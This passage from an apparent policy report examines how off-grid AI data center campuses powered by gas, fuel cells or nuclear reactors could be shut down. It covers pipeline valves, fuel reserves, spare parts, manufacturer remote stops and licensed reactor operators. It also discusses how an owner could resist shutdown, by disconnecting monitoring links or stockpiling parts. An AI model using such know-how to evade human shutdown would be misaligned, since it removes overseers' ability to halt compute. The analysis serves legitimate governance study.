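| Metering and pressure control | A station measures the gas and adjusts its pressure for the generators | The pipeline company up to the meter, the plant's operator after it |

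Several steps in supplying gas need electricity. Processing plants use it, as do the pumps and controls at many wells. Some pipeline compressors burn gas from the pipe, but others have electric motors. Much of this electricity comes from the public grid, so a campus with no grid connection may still depend on the grid for its fuel.

Holbrook and colleagues note that an operator may have to reduce output if the gas's composition drifts outside the range its engines or turbines can accept.

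### How much gas a gigawatt burns

The engines and small turbines at data centers use roughly 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour, which is an efficiency of 38 percent. For a 1 GW plant at full output:

1,000,000 kW × 24 hours × 9,000 Btu per kWh = 216 billion Btu a day

A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so the plant burns about 208 million cubic feet a day.

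The gas contract for the Nexus campus at Hubbard, Texas, implies a similar figure. The campus is expected to serve Anthropic, according to Baxtel, an industry directory. Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, has agreed to supply it with 150 million cubic feet a day. Holbrook and colleagues say this is enough for about 750 MW of engines, which works out at 200 million cubic feet a day per gigawatt. But they may have calculated the 750 MW from an assumed efficiency, so this isn't a fully independent check.

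More efficient plants need less gas per gigawatt. ChemAnalyst's *Homer City Redevelopment forges partnership with EQT* reports that a 4.4 GW plant planned for a Pennsylvania AI campus can get up to 665 billion Btu of gas a day. That is about 146 million cubic feet a day per gigawatt, a plausible amount for a combined-cycle plant.

### How long a site could run after its supply stops

If someone closed the valve at the far end of the lateral, the plant could run for perhaps an hour on the gas still in the pipe. An 18-mile pipe, 24 inches across, holds roughly 17 million cubic feet of gas at ordinary pipeline pressure. That is two hours of fuel for a 1 GW plant, but the pressure would drop too low for the generators before the pipe was empty.

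To last longer, the site needs stored fuel. Gas shrinks about 600-fold when cooled to a liquid at −162°C, so one day's supply would take up about 9,800 cubic meters, or four Olympic swimming pools. A tanker truck carries around 45 cubic meters of liquefied natural gas (LNG), so one day's reserve is about 220 truckloads, each enough to run the plant for six or seven minutes.

The gas industry builds much larger stores. BIC Magazine's *Cheniere Corpus Christi Stage 4 expansion advances through federal environmental review* describes planned tanks of 220,000 cubic meters each at an export terminal. BIC Magazine's *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects* describes a storage plant in Virginia with a capacity of 1.1 million dekatherms (a dekatherm is a million Btu), though the article gives this figure as a daily rate, presumably by mistake. A 1 GW power plant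 could empty the Virginia store in five days, and refilling it would take 110 days because the storage plant can liquefy only 10,000 dekatherms a day.

A campus could also stretch its reserve by switching off most of its chips.

| Fuel available to a 1 GW plant | At full load | At one twentieth of full load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gas left in the lateral | about an hour | most of a day |
| 9,800 cubic meters of LNG | 1 day | 20 days |
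| The Virginia storage plant | 5 days | over 3 months |
| One export-terminal tank | about 3 weeks | over a year |

One twentieth of the load is 50 MW, enough for about 38,000 H100 chips. So cutting off the gas would quickly stop most of a campus's computing, but a site with a day's fuel in reserve could keep a substantial cluster running for weeks. A plant with hundreds of engines could easily do this by running a few of them, but a plant with a handful of large turbines might struggle to run at such a low load.

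### Contracts and backup supplies

A firm gas contract obliges the pipeline company to carry up to a fixed amount each day between named points, sometimes at a minimum pressure. Under an interruptible contract, the company can cut deliveries when the pipeline is full, which tends to happen in cold weather, when homes need gas for heating. Contracts for data centers can be large. S&P Global reports that Atmos Pipeline agreed to ship about 30 billion cubic feet a year to a Texas data center with its own gas plant, enough to support roughly 400 MW running constantly.

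A firm transport contract reserves space in a pipeline but doesn't ensure that a producer has gas to put in it. The buyer needs a separate supply contract for that, and both contracts usually excuse the seller when something beyond its control, such as extreme weather, prevents delivery.

A second pipeline connection protects against some failures. Homer City will be able to draw on two pipeline systems, so a burst pipe or a dispute with one company would not necessarily stop the plant. The second connection would help less if wells froze across the region that supplies both pipelines. Anyone trying to stop the plant by cutting off its fuel would also have to get both pipelines closed.

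Dual-fuel generators can switch from gas to diesel or another liquid fuel. Generating a gigawatt would burn about 1.6 million gallons of diesel a day. Ordinary tanks can hold diesel, so a reserve of a few days is simpler to keep than with LNG, but resupply would still take around 200 trucks a day.

Trucks are more practical for a small plant. VoltaGrid and similar suppliers truck in compressed gas while a site waits for its pipeline, according to Holbrook and colleagues. A 50 MW plant would need about 11 truckloads of LNG a day, or more truckloads of compressed gas because it is less dense. Trucks could therefore keep part of a large campus running after its pipeline closed, if drivers and suppliers were willing to deliver.

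### The Texas freeze of February 2021

The 2021 freeze severely tested the gas supply to power plants. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that gas production in Texas fell by almost half, from 21.3 billion cubic feet a day to about 11.8 billion on February 17. Wells and gathering lines froze, and some producers shut their wells in advance to prevent damage. Icy roads kept crews from reaching equipment.

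The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, investigated the blackouts with NERC, the grid reliability body. Their November 2021 report covered Texas and neighboring states, where 1,045 generating units failed or lost output during the cold. Frozen equipment at the power plants caused 44 percent of the failures, and fuel problems, mostly gas shortages, caused 31 percent.

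The inquiry also found that the gas and electricity shortages made each other worse. When grid operators ordered blackouts to save the grid, some utilities cut power to wells and gas processing plants. Less gas then reached the power stations, which deepened the electricity shortage. Most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers to spare from blackouts.

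That June, Texas passed a law to address these problems. It required state agencies to map the gas facilities that power plants rely on. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, now requires those facilities to prepare for cold weather and can seek fines of up to $1 million a day for serious violations. Critical facilities must also identify themselves to their utilities so that the utilities can avoid cutting their power during a blackout. NERC has also introduced cold-weather standards, but only for generators on the main grid.

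These changes haven't removed the risk everywhere. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott sharply reduced gas production in Appalachia, and utilities in the Southeast cut off customers. FERC and NERC then urged lawmakers to set reliability rules for gas infrastructure like those for the grid.

The freeze weakens the argument that a campus with its own power plant could keep running through a long regional blackout. If the blackout also shut down gas wells and processing plants, the campus could run out of fuel. It might still have power when its neighbors didn't if its gas came from outside the affected region or if the reforms kept electricity flowing to gas facilities.

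### Project Jupiter's missing pipeline

Project Jupiter, the campus in southern New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, needs a lateral pipeline about 18 miles long. Grant County Beat's *BLM issues rights of way for Green Chile natural gas pipeline* reports that the gas would come from an existing El Paso Natural Gas pipeline. Transwestern, part of Energy Transfer, applied to FERC in January 2026 to build the lateral, which could deliver 400,000 dekatherms a day, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A plant that uses 9,000 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour could generate about 1.85 GW from that supply. The fuel cells that Oracle now plans to use should generate more electricity from the same gas.

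Transwestern used a procedure that lets a pipeline company build without a full review if nobody objects. The advocacy group Public Citizen and FERC's staff both protested. In July, FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) set out a timetable for studying the pipeline's effects.

The route also crossed state land, and New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission twice. New Project Media's *New Mexico denies state land access for gas pipeline* reports that the first refusal blocked 0.63 miles, less than 4 percent of the route.

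The pipeline was due to open on August 15, but the day before, Transwestern postponed the opening to February 1, 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027, and full output from the power plant only in mid-2028.

The federal government has been trying to speed up the pipeline's approval. The Interior Department approved a crossing of 16 miles of public land after a 14-day review, and FERC's staff concluded that the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, according to WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, wants the review to include the data center's emissions. He argued in October that the project "cannot function without the pipeline", according to KANW's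 *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (2026). Later that month, Howland's *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects* (2026) reported that the commission wanted to make such approvals easier in general.

By then the data center's buildings were nearly complete but had no power. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) describes more than 4,000 workers on the site, while construction of the power plant had not begun. The plant still lacks an air permit, so the pipeline is not the only cause of the delay. In November, the developers and the state asked to postpone the permit hearing, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). A postponement would probably leave the permit decision to the administration of incoming governor Deb Haaland,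 who plans to pause large data center projects. The developers are also negotiating with the local utility for backup power, so Project Jupiter may still get a grid connection.

New Mexico officials have delayed one of the largest AI campuses in the country by months on land, water and pollution grounds, without needing any authority over AI. But the delay came before any gas was flowing, and a land commissioner who can refuse a new pipeline may have no quick way to close one that is already running.

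### Who controls the valve

Outsiders who control the fuel supply have strong leverage over an off-grid gas plant. Closing the plant's lateral, the branch pipeline that supplies it, would shut down the data center campus in about an hour if the campus had no stored fuel. If the lateral serves only the campus, as Public Citizen says Project Jupiter's would, no other customers would lose gas.

The pipeline company controls the valve and would presumably want a lawful order before breaking its contract to deliver gas. It may also have a larger stake in the campus than a utility would. Williams, the pipeline company behind Meta's plant in Ohio, is investing about $17 billion in more than 5 GW of power projects. NS Energy's *Williams to build 2.5GW Project Argo power plant in Texas* describes a plant that Williams will build separate from the local grid, with gas arriving through new pipelines.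 A Williams division will manage the gas supply, and the company's contract with the data center company lasts 20 years. Officials seeking a shutdown would have fewer companies to deal with, but Williams would have a strong financial reason to resist.

Some developers plan to build their own gas pipelines. Crusoe applied to build one to the power plant at Abilene, Texas, where a pipeline that stays within the state needs few federal approvals. Another developer has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile line, far less than the $5 billion cost of a power plant for a gigawatt of computing. But a private line still connects to a larger pipeline, whose operator can stop the flow where the two meet.

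Owning the gas wells too would remove this quick way to stop a campus, but it would be much harder for a developer to do. Fermi America says its planned campus near Amarillo lies on top of one of the country's largest known gas fields, according to S&P Global, but the site would still need wells and processing equipment. Output from a new shale well typically falls by more than half in the first year, so the developer of a 1 GW campus would have to keep drilling to maintain its supply. If the drilling crews stopped work, the campus might not run short for months. Some bitcoin miners already generate power at the well, though on a far smaller scale. Among the large AI projects, Microsoft's agreement with Chevron may come closest, because Chevron produces gas in West Texas and could supply the power plant from its own wells. Microsoft would still depend on Chevron for both the gas and the electricity.

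## Maintenance and spare parts for turbines and engines

A gas plant can run for weeks or months after losing its supply of spare parts, usually far longer than it could without gas. Turbines and engines wear out at fairly predictable rates, and their owners depend on manufacturers and specialist workshops for parts and much of the skilled work. The leverage this gives outsiders depends on which parts wear out first and how many of them the owner can store.

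### What wears out in a turbine

A gas turbine has few moving parts, but its hottest parts work close to the limits of their materials. Combustors, where the fuel burns, crack and oxidize. The first rows of blades slowly stretch under heat and centrifugal force, and the ceramic coatings that protect them flake off. The bearings that support the shaft also wear, faster if the oil is dirty or the shaft vibrates.

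Service intervals are similar for most makes of gas turbine, according to *What are the factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines?*, a guide from the British engineering institute TWI. Technicians inspect the combustor after 8,000 equivalent operating hours and the parts in the path of the hot gas after 24,000. Equivalent hours count starts and other hard use as extra running time. A turbine that runs steadily would reach the first inspection after about one year and the second after about three.

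According to VBR Turbine Partners' *Overview hot section & major overhaul process* (2025), the LM2500 and LM6000, the two most common aeroderivative turbines, need a hot-section overhaul every three to four years and a major overhaul every six to eight. For a major overhaul, a crew removes the turbine and ships it to a workshop, where technicians take it apart and decide which parts to repair or replace. The workshop company ProEnergy guarantees to finish the work in 120 days. An owner who can swap in another turbine loses much less time. GE Vernova, which makes both models, advertises exchanges in as little as two days.

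VBR estimates that a major overhaul of an LM6000 costs €3.5–4.5 million. The turbine produces about 57 MW, enough to power chips that would earn that much in roughly two days at market rents. So an AI company can easily afford spare parts, and even whole spare turbines if it can get them.

Parts can also fail long before they are due for replacement. Combined Cycle Journal's *7FUG24* describes a plant with four large gas turbines where rings inside the combustors began shedding flakes of oxidized metal after 5,000 hours. The plant replaced the rings in 2022, in 2023, and then a third time with better materials. It also had to replace 61 transition pieces, the ducts that carry hot gas from the combustors to the blades. Only seven lasted until the overhaul at 32,000 hours.

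### What wears out in an engine

A piston engine runs cooler than a turbine but has many more parts that rub, spark or open and close. Each spark erodes the plug's electrodes, which widens the gap and raises the voltage needed to cross it. Valves gradually sink into their seats, so technicians have to adjust them. Heat and combustion products degrade the oil, which also picks up traces of metal from worn parts. Operators send samples to a laboratory to find out when to change the oil and which parts are wearing too fast.

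Most of the figures below come from *Beyond the Owner's Manual* (Snyder and Devine, 2014), a guide from the engine maker Caterpillar. The oil interval comes from Clarke Energy, which distributes Jenbacher engines, the kind that will power the Shackelford County campus. The calendar times assume that an engine runs 8,000 hours a year.

| Work | Running hours between services | Calendar time | Hours to do the work |
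| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change oil and filters | 1,000–2,000 | 6–13 weeks | — |
| Replace spark plugs | 2,000–5,000 | 3–8 months | — |
| Top-end overhaul: cylinder heads and valves | about 20,000 | 2.5 years | 24–36 |
| In-frame overhaul: also pistons, cylinder liners, turbochargers and bearings | about 40,000 | 5 years | 36–60 |
| Major overhaul: complete rebuild in a workshop | about 80,000 | 10 years | 200–250, plus transport |

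Maintenance intervals vary by engine model. Jenbacher (2026) gives 60,000 hours before the first major overhaul of its Type 6 engines, which include the 4.5 MW model popular at data centers. An upgrade package can extend that to 80,000 hours, according to Jenbacher's *Lifetime Extension Upgrade Type 6E/F/J-versions*, but the package includes overhauling the engine's core. Wärtsilä schedules piston and cylinder-head work on a much larger engine after 18,000 hours. The work takes 10 to 25 days, depending on staffing and whether a spare set of parts is ready.

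Engines need regular maintenance throughout the long gap before a major overhaul, though that gap can make them seem more independent than they are. Latitude Media quotes an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that an engine which runs 40,000 to 80,000 hours before its first major maintenance can support a data center for more than 11 years at 80 percent use. The 11-year figure holds only at the top of that range, and only if someone keeps changing the oil and spark plugs and rebuilds the cylinder heads several times.

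With clean pipeline gas and careful monitoring, operators can safely run engines longer than the maintenance intervals in owners' manuals. Snyder and Devine call these intervals "quite conservative", because manufacturers write them partly for remote engines that technicians rarely visit.

### Fuel-cell stacks

The stacks that generate electricity in fuel cells wear out, even though they have no pistons or blades. Pandey and colleagues report that a stack lasts about five to six years and that replacing stacks accounts for around 65 percent of service costs.

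Bloom Energy builds its units from stacks of about one kilowatt each, so the 2.45 GW plant for Project Jupiter would contain around 2.5 million stacks. Once replacements reached a steady rate, the plant would need 410 to 490 MW of new or refurbished stacks a year, or between a fifth and a quarter of Bloom's planned annual output of 2 GW.

Holbrook and colleagues add that Bloom's own staff do most of the operation and maintenance at its sites. If Bloom withdrew them, the campus would have to find other people who could run an unusual machine, perhaps within days, although the stacks would last for years.

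### Keeping 500 engines running

A 2 GW plant of high-speed engines needs several hundred of them. If 500 engines each run 8,000 hours a year, together they run 4 million hours. With a minor service every 2,000 hours, the plant's staff perform 2,000 services a year, or almost 40 a week. A top-end overhaul every 20,000 hours adds 200 jobs a year, about four a week. Major overhauls at 60,000 hours add a little more than one a week.

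The top-end overhauls need little spare capacity, because four a week at 36 hours each would keep less than one engine out of service on average. The parts and labor are a larger burden. The 4.5 MW Jenbacher has 24 cylinders, so a plant with 500 of these engines has 12,000 spark plugs. If a plug lasts 2,000 to 4,000 hours, the plant uses 24,000 to 48,000 a year.

A year's supply of spark plugs would probably fit in a shipping container. Filters and oil are bulkier but easy to store. Cylinder heads are heavier and more expensive, and 200 top-end overhauls a year could use 4,800 of them.

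Skilled technicians are harder to stockpile than spare parts. Jenbacher's *Reliable Expertise*, a 2023 service brochure, reports more than 1,200 certified field technicians worldwide and more than 25,000 engines delivered. The 620 engines permitted at Shackelford County equal about 2.5 percent of the engines delivered. An operator that hires and trains its own mechanics depends less on visiting ones, and a supplier like VoltaGrid presumably must do this at such a scale.

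### The same fleet with no deliveries

Suppose that deliveries of parts and visits by outside technicians stop on the same day, while the plant's own staff keep coming to work. A rough model shows how long the spare engines could cover the losses. It is an illustration, and it assumes the following:

- The plant has 500 engines of 4.5 MW, and 400 of them at full output can carry the whole load of 1,800 MW. It can therefore lose 100 engines before it has to switch off any chips.
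- The engines are at different points in their service cycles, so the same number come due each week.
- An engine stops for good when it reaches a service that the staff can't perform.
- Two more engines a week break down in ways that the staff can't repair. This rate is a guess.

| What the plant has in store | Engines lost per week | Time until the spare engines are gone | Time until the plant can carry only half the load |
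| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40 + 2 | 2.4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Plenty of oil, filters and plugs | 4 + 2 | 4 months | 1 year |
| Also parts for top-end and in-frame overhauls, and staff who can do them | 1.3 + 2 | 7 months | 21 months |

The time in the first row is unrealistically short. No operator would run such a plant without a stock of oil and spark plugs, and an engine can keep running after its service is due. Staff could also take parts from engines that no longer run to repair others. At a new campus, none of the engines would need a top-end overhaul for about two and a half years, but many would then need one at about the same time.

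If ten engines a week broke down instead of two, the spares would last only seven weeks in the second row and nine in the third. Breakdowns could become that frequent if the staff had relied heavily on the manufacturer to diagnose faults.

The plant could last far longer on a small part of its load. One twentieth of the load is 90 MW, which 20 engines can supply. If the plant had nothing in stock and its engines were on average halfway to their next minor service, the engines would have a total of 500,000 running hours left. They could run 20 at a time for almost three years, although chip failures might reduce the computing sooner. The idle engines would also have to survive storage. The staff should run a few engines near full output instead of many at low output, because Caterpillar's engines build up oil and deposits if they run for long at 60 percent load or less.

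A turbine plant has fewer machines, so each loss matters more. The plant described earlier has nine 30 MW turbines and needs seven to carry the load. If each turbine needs a hot-section overhaul every three to four years, two or three come due in a typical year. The two spares would last 8 to 11 months if no turbine failed early.

### Who makes the parts

Turbine blades are probably the hardest parts to replace. Makers cast the most demanding blades as single crystals of nickel alloy, because the boundaries between crystals are weak at high temperature. The alloys and coatings use metals such as rhenium, cobalt, tantalum and yttrium. Pandey and colleagues report that four companies dominate Western production of blades and vanes: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. These companies also supply makers of civilian and military jet engines, so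 a data center's order competes with orders for aircraft.

In December 2025, China had export controls on yttrium and other metals. An export ban would take a long time to affect a turbine already running, because blade makers would first use up their stocks of metal and the turbine's owner would use up its spare blades. A ban would also give leverage to the Chinese government rather than to officials or the public near the campus.

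Piston engines are much less exposed. They run at around 600–700°C, so most of an engine can be ordinary iron, steel and aluminum, and only the hottest parts need nickel and cobalt alloys. Bloom claims its fuel cells don't depend on China for any critical minerals, though it discloses little about what is in them.

Owners often have alternatives to the original manufacturer. ProEnergy sells parts for the LM2500 and LM6000 that it says meet or exceed the usual guidelines, and it keeps hot sections, blades and control units in stock. It also builds a near-copy of the LM6000 around engine cores from Boeing 747s. If GE Vernova refused to service a campus, the owner could try ProEnergy. A government that wanted to cut off parts would also have to restrict independent workshops, and perhaps dealers in used machines.

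Engine buyers have a wider choice of manufacturers. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 companies with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. But one maker's cylinder head won't fit another's engine, so an owner with 500 engines from one company can't easily switch suppliers. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, has its headquarters in Austria, so a restriction on its exports could affect American campuses. The company also has a large operation in Wisconsin, however.

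### Whether a manufacturer can stop an engine

Manufacturers can closely monitor the machines they have sold. Jenbacher's brochure describes a real-time data connection that lets its staff follow an engine's condition. More than 12,000 of its systems were under remote management in 2023, and its support team solved over 60 percent of customer-reported problems without a site visit. Plants that run without the grid, in island mode, can rely heavily on this support. A Mexican dairy company has Jenbacher staff remotely monitor its three island-mode engines because a failure would interrupt production.

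The brochure also advertises "engine monitoring and remote control", so Jenbacher could plausibly send a stop command to some engines. But it might not be able to stop an engine whose owner wanted to keep it running, because the owner could probably disconnect the data link. The owner would then lose Jenbacher's help. Jenbacher's clearest power is to withhold that help, along with parts and technicians.

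A government could require manufacturers to build in a remote stop that owners can't disable. This would work faster than withholding maintenance and spare parts, but hackers could target it, and it wouldn't cover engines already installed unless their owners had to refit them.

Without such a device, control over parts is useful mainly in a long dispute. An operator that refused inspections for a year could see its spare capacity shrink and would know roughly when it would have to start switching off chips. It could also anticipate the threat and stockpile parts beforehand. Withholding parts would hardly help in an emergency that officials have to end within hours or days, because even the plant with no parts in store could carry its full load for more than two weeks.

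## Nuclear-powered campuses: fuel, operators and shutdown orders

A gas-fired campus could run for about an hour after its pipeline closed, whereas a large nuclear reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings. A campus with its own reactor would therefore be the hardest kind to stop by cutting off its fuel. It would also be under the closest official supervision. In the United States, only federally licensed operators may run a commercial reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects these reactors, can order one to shut down immediately. The comparison is still mostly hypothetical, because nearly all the nuclear power that AI companies have agreed to buy will reach them over the public grid.

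### What the companies have bought

AI companies have signed contracts with owners of working nuclear plants, owners who are restarting closed plants, and developers of small modular reactors. A small modular reactor produces up to about 300 MW, and its makers hope to build most of it in a factory. The table lists the main deals and one restart that has no AI customer.

| Plant or supplier | Buyer | Capacity | Status in late 2026 | Delivery |
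| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crane, Pennsylvania (restart) | Microsoft | 835 MW | Due to restart in 2027 | Grid |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa (restart) | Google, for most of the output | about 610 MW | Restart planned for 2029 | Grid |
| Palisades, Michigan (restart) | Rural electric cooperatives | 805 MW | Fuel loaded, not yet running | Grid |
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Amazon | 1,920 MW by 2032 | Running | 300 MW directly at first, then all by grid |
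| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | Amazon | 190 MW of new capacity | Running; new capacity due 2030–2032 | Grid |
| Constellation's plants in the PJM region | Google | 890 MW new, 2,700 MW existing | Running; new capacity from 2028 | Grid |
| Clinton, Illinois | Meta | about 1,100 MW | Running; contract starts in 2027 | Grid |
| Kairos Power | Google | 500 MW by 2035 | First 50 MW plant due in 2030 | Grid for the first plant |
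| X-energy | Amazon | up to 960 MW at the first site | Not built | Grid |
| Oklo | Meta | up to 1,200 MW | Not built | Grid |
| TerraPower | Meta | up to 2,800 MW | Not built | Not settled |

No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began to decommission it, according to KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*. Palisades is the closest to doing so. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that by the end of November, workers had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) and closed the reactor vessel. They still had to test the safety systems, heat the reactor to its operating temperature, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

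Crane, the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island, will supply Microsoft under a 20-year contract without a private line to the company's data centers. Crane's owner, Constellation, got federal approval to transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights to the reactor from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The case of Duane Arnold is slightly less clear because Google plans a data center near the plant. But a local cooperative will also buy about 50 MW of the plant's output, and the Energy Department, which is lending its owner up to $1.9 billion, describes the plant as an addition to the general power supply, according to Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026).

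Constellation's newer deals also use the grid. Google's contract pays for better turbines, steam generators and controls at 11 reactors, and Constellation will deliver the power through the PJM grid, according to *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid* (Krishnan, 2026). FOX 5 DC's *Amazon, Constellation back expansion of Maryland’s only nuclear plant* reports that all the electricity from Calvert Cliffs will continue to flow to PJM.

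Susquehanna is the only case in which an AI company began with a private nuclear supply, and it has been moving to grid supply. In 2024, Amazon bought a data center campus beside the plant, with a direct connection that carried up to 300 MW. After federal regulators refused to let the direct supply grow, Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen Energy, signed a larger contract under which Talen sends its power to the grid and the local utility delivers it to Amazon. World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership* reports that they planned to rewire the site in spring 2026. Talen's chief executive told investors in August that a grid-connected site is more reliable and cheaper than "any behind-the-meter solution", according to a transcript of the call. By then Talen was selling only grid-connected supply (Talen Energy, 2026), so he had reason to praise it.

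A utility can disconnect any of these data centers without shutting down the reactor that nominally supplies it, so the contracts leave control through the grid about as strong as before.

The first reactors built for a single customer may serve a chemical plant. In November, the NRC permitted X-energy to build four reactors at Long Mott, Texas, mainly to make steam for a Dow factory. The company needs a separate license before it can load fuel (Kovaleski, *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*). Fermi America has asked the NRC to license four large reactors for Project Matador, its planned Texas campus.

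### Refueling a large reactor

Operators of a large American reactor replace about a third of its fuel at a time. They shut the reactor down and let it cool, and workers remove the lid of the reactor vessel and flood the space above it. A crane-like machine then lifts the spent fuel assemblies out under water, which blocks their radiation, and lowers fresh ones in. The outage usually takes a month or more, because crews also inspect and repair equipment they can't reach while the reactor is running. A thousand or more temporary workers may come to the site.

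Refueling outages can last longer than planned. Talen shut down Unit 2 at Susquehanna in March 2025 to refuel it and in May found that it needed extra maintenance, according to Reuters (2025). Talen's spending on energy that quarter rose from $176 million to $252 million. A campus with one reactor and no grid connection couldn't buy replacement power, so it would need a second reactor or a large gas plant, or it would have to switch off its chips for a month or two at each refueling. Constellation's fleet produced 93 percent of its maximum possible output in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in ANS's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. That is an excellent record for a power station, but over a year it would still equal about 25 days of lost output.

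Refueling at Palisades shows how much a reactor's owner can depend on outsiders. In September, a fuel assembly tipped about 30 degrees after the refueling machine released it, and the damage kept the machine from picking it up again. Holtec, the owner, had a special canister designed and built in two weeks, but workers couldn't use it until the NRC amended Holtec's license, according to WVPE's *Regulators approve plan to remove damaged fuel assembly at Palisades* (2026). The NRC approved the amendment on an emergency basis without a public hearing, and workers removed the assembly about a month after Holtec announced the problem. The NRC could have delayed the restart by taking longer to approve the amendment.

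Three factories make nearly all the fuel assemblies for large American reactors: Westinghouse's in South Carolina, Framatome's in Washington state and Global Nuclear Fuel's in North Carolina. They make each batch for a particular reactor, and owners order it a year or more ahead. The country's only large commercial enrichment plant belongs to Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German owners.

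Uranium is far easier to store than gas. One refueling of a reactor the size of Palisades takes around 70 fuel assemblies, perhaps half a dozen truckloads, while a 1 GW gas plant would use 220 truckloads of LNG in a day. An owner who feared a fuel embargo could keep a spare batch on site and run the reactor for another 18 to 24 months, provided a crew would come to load it.

### How long a core could last

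If someone stopped fuel deliveries on a random day, an average reactor would have 9 to 12 months left before its next scheduled refueling. Operators could keep it running past that date by letting its output decline as the uranium runs down, which they call coastdown. Output falls by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point a day, so the reactor would reach half power in 7 to 14 weeks.

Operators could also make the fuel last longer by reducing power early. A core with enough fuel for 18 months at full output would last about three years at half output, and half of Palisades' output would still run about 300,000 H100 chips.

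The legal limit comes sooner. A reactor's license requires certain tests every 18 or 24 months, many of which can be done only while the reactor is off, and it generally allows them to be delayed by no more than 25 percent of that interval. The NRC also limits how much energy a plant may extract from each fuel rod, because the metal tubes around the uranium weaken with use. An operator who ignored these limits could probably keep a reactor running for some time, but the risk of leaks and undetected faults would grow.

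### Refueling without stopping, or hardly refueling at all

Some newer designs avoid the refueling outage. X-energy's reactor holds about 220,000 graphite balls, each the size of a billiard ball and full of tiny coated grains of uranium. Balls drop out at the bottom while the reactor runs. A machine sends those with useful fuel left back to the top and replaces the spent ones.

A reactor that refuels continuously needs a steady supply of fuel. At X-energy's design figures, one 80 MW reactor uses about 1.2 kilograms of uranium a day, or some 170 fresh fuel balls. Because the reactor is always adding fuel, designers keep little surplus in the core, and output would probably begin to fall within weeks or months if the supply of fresh balls stopped. An owner could build up a reserve, and a year's supply for four reactors would fill about 47 cubic meters, less than a large shipping container,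 although nuclear safety rules would require the owner to spread it out.

Other companies plan to load enough fuel to last for years. Radiant is developing a 1 MW reactor in a container and expects it to run for about five years before refueling. Each unit would power only about 760 H100 chips, so a large campus would need hundreds of them. Oklo has advertised ten years or more between refuelings for a larger design. The US Navy has submarine reactors that run for over 30 years on one core, but they use weapons-grade uranium, which no civilian owner could get.

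Long-lived and compact cores generally need fuel with more of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Ordinary reactor fuel contains up to 5 percent, while many of the new designs need between 5 and 20 percent, a grade known as HALEU. X-energy, Kairos, TerraPower, Oklo and Radiant all plan to use it. The four reactors at Long Mott would need about 1.7 tonnes a year. Centrus, an American company that has been making HALEU for the Energy Department, was producing about 0.9 tonnes a year in 2025. The department also decides which reactor companies get HALEU from government stocks. For at least the next few years, Washington can delay these reactors by withholding their first load of fuel, but it loses most of that leverage once a reactor has ten years' worth inside it.

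### The people in the control room

Federal rules for existing reactors allow only someone with an NRC operator's license, or a trainee under that person's supervision, to handle the controls. While a single reactor is running, each shift must have at least two senior operators and two operators. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, with another licensed person at the controls.

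Covering every hour of the year takes five or six crews, so one reactor needs at least 20 to 24 licensed people. Each license is for a particular plant, lasts six years and ends if the holder leaves the company. Training a new operator commonly takes a year and a half or more. A few dozen people could therefore lawfully stop a reactor by refusing to work, and the owner couldn't replace them quickly. Gas-plant crews lack this protection because running a piston engine doesn't require a federal license.

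Restarts show how scarce these people are. Duane Arnold kept a few dozen employees when it closed, and most of the hundreds who lost their jobs left the area. At Palisades, nine of 15 operators recently failed their examination, according to Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises a group that opposes the restart. His claim appears in The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026), which also reports that the NRC found employees in two departments hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The NRC found no safety violations there, but workers who are afraid to raise safety concerns probably can't be counted on to defy their employer over an AI system.

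The NRC also stations its own inspectors, normally at least two, at every operating plant. They can walk into the control room, read the logs and notice if the owner starts to ignore its license. They can't operate the reactor, and only senior officials could order it to stop.

New reactors may need fewer people. The NRC has accepted a plan by NuScale, which designs small reactors, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. In 2024 the NRC proposed Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. Under the proposal, if a plant's safety didn't depend on human action, its owner could train and certify operators itself, without the NRC examining each one. These operators could work away from the site, but they would have to be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they worked. In a 2020 paper on very small reactors, NRC staff had raised the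 possibility of remote and even autonomous operation.

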